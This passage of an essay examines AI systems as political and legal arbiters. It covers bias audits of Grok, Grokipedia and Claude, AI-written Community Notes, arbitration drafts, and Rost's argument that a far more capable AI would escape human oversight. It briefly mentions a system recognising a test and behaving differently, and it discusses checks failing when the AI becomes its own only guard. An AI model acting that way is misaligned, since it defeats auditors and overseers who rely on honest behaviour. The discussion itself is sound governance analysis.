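*What did Elon change?* examines the direction of slant in a different product, Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI generates with Grok. The 2025 analysis found that Grokipedia's entries on members of the US Congress and the British parliament tended to rely on weaker sources than Wikipedia's. Its entries on Keir Starmer, then the Labour prime minister, and the Democratic congresswoman Pramila Jayapal also gave more prominence to alleged controversies than Wikipedia's did. Both politicians are on the left, but these two entries can't establish a pattern because they were picked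 for differing so much from Wikipedia's.

### What speaks for a machine

An AI system can decide the same case twice without remembering the first decision, which no judge can do. Suppose an auditor gives a system 1,000 disputes over public tenders and runs each one twice, changing only whether the complaining company belongs to a government supporter or an opposition supporter, and the outcome changes in 40 disputes. If the system ignores politics, those changes are random and should split about evenly. If 30 of the 40 favour the government's supporter, the auditor should be suspicious, since chance would produce a split that uneven only about once in 450 such audits.

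Anthropic applied a similar method to politics in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025). It gave models 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for the same help from opposite political sides, and checked whether the two answers were equally thorough and willing. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94 percent of pairs, compared with 97 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66 percent for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the result, and a Claude model did the main grading. But Anthropic published the method, so its rivals can repeat the test, whereas nobody could have rerun Hindenburg's decisions with the parties reversed.

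Matched cases are good at revealing favouritism towards people but poor at revealing a slant in how a system reads a rule. A system that always gives more weight to a bidder's size than to its price will treat government and opposition supporters alike and still favour big companies. The AAA's system could inherit a preference of this kind from the 1,500 awards it learned from, and would then apply it consistently in every case. An audit is also of little use if the developer changes the system the next day, or if the system can recognise a test and behaves differently in it.

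Wack and Warren cite a comparison by Renault and colleagues on 188 posts that three professional fact-checkers had rated. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3 percent). This is encouraging evidence of Grok's accuracy but weak evidence of its impartiality, because the posts on which professionals disagree are often political, and a biased verdict on those posts can easily match one of the three fact-checkers' ratings.

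### Stopping and ruling

Constant held that an arbiter may stop others but never act in their place. This limit applies to AI better than his reasons for trusting a king do, because it reduces the harm an arbiter can do whatever its motives are. A system that can only suspend a suspicious tender until a person has reviewed it will at worst cause a delay, while one that awards contracts can give a large contract to the wrong company. According to McCarthy Tétrault, Diella was going to help draft the terms of each tender, including who may bid and the price limits. That is the work of an active power, since a rule about who may bid can decide a tender before anyone has made an offer.

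A system that can only refuse can still end up governing. If it disqualifies every bidder but one, it has picked the winner. Constant's distinction between preventing and governing also weakens when the power to prevent is used often, and software that checks every tender would use it daily.

Several current arrangements reverse Constant's design by having AI make proposals that people can stop. The AAA's human arbitrator can reject an AI draft. On X, AI accounts have been able to write Community Notes since 2025, but a note appears only if enough human raters with different political views find it helpful, as R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* describes. Eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 percent of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. This seems reasonable, because the bots can write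 any number of notes but can't publish one that only one political camp approves.

It depends on people continuing to do the checking. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* reports a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used data from the three months before Grok's introduction to project participation in Community Notes without it. Requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Three months is a short period from which to project a trend, and other changes at X may explain part of the drop. But if Grok does draw people away, it is weakening a system that gives people a veto, while no one can overrule Grok itself.

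Reviewers can also keep their formal power but stop using it. A Canadian decision set aside an arbitral award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone would detect this when the text contains no obvious errors such as invented facts. The AAA could make detection easier by showing the parties the AI's draft next to the final award. An arbitrator who never changed a word across dozens of cases would then need to explain why.

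### When nobody can follow the reasoning

Many people already accept verdicts they can't easily check. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4 percent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, while most of the rest referred vaguely to reports or searches. A determined user can still look up the facts. The problem is harder if the arbiter is so much more capable than the people it judges that they could not assess its reasons even if it disclosed all of them.

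In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled think at roughly the same level. He sets six conditions for any authority, including that it be accountable, limited in scope, and possible to correct or shut down. He applies them first to existing unelected institutions, and then to a hypothetical superintelligent system with limited powers, which fails four of the six for structural reasons. Better institutions might repair two of these failures by restricting what the system may decide and ensuring that government can continue if the system stops working.

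Rost sees no institutional remedy for the other two. Liberal theories of legitimacy require reasons that citizens can follow. Republican theories require that citizens can effectively contest power, even when nobody abuses it, and people can't contest a decision if they have no way to tell whether it was arbitrary. A system's greater knowledge doesn't help because, as the philosopher David Estlund has argued, expertise alone gives nobody the right to command.

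Rost also argues that the checks on such a system would weaken together, because they all rely on the same human ability to oversee it. The circle of guards that Hurwicz described needs several people who can each judge what another is doing. If a court, a parliament and an auditor all had to ask the AI system itself whether its ruling was sound, it would be the only guard. Having rival systems check one another would help only if they had different makers and different blind spots.

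People could still judge an arbiter they don't understand by its record. Raz thought that authority can be legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People can sometimes assess this from results. A government can check that a contract went to the lowest valid bid without knowing how the system found it. But when a president and a parliament dispute who has broken the constitution, there is often no agreed right answer to check the ruling against. The losing side then could not tell a biased decision from a correct one that it didn't understand.
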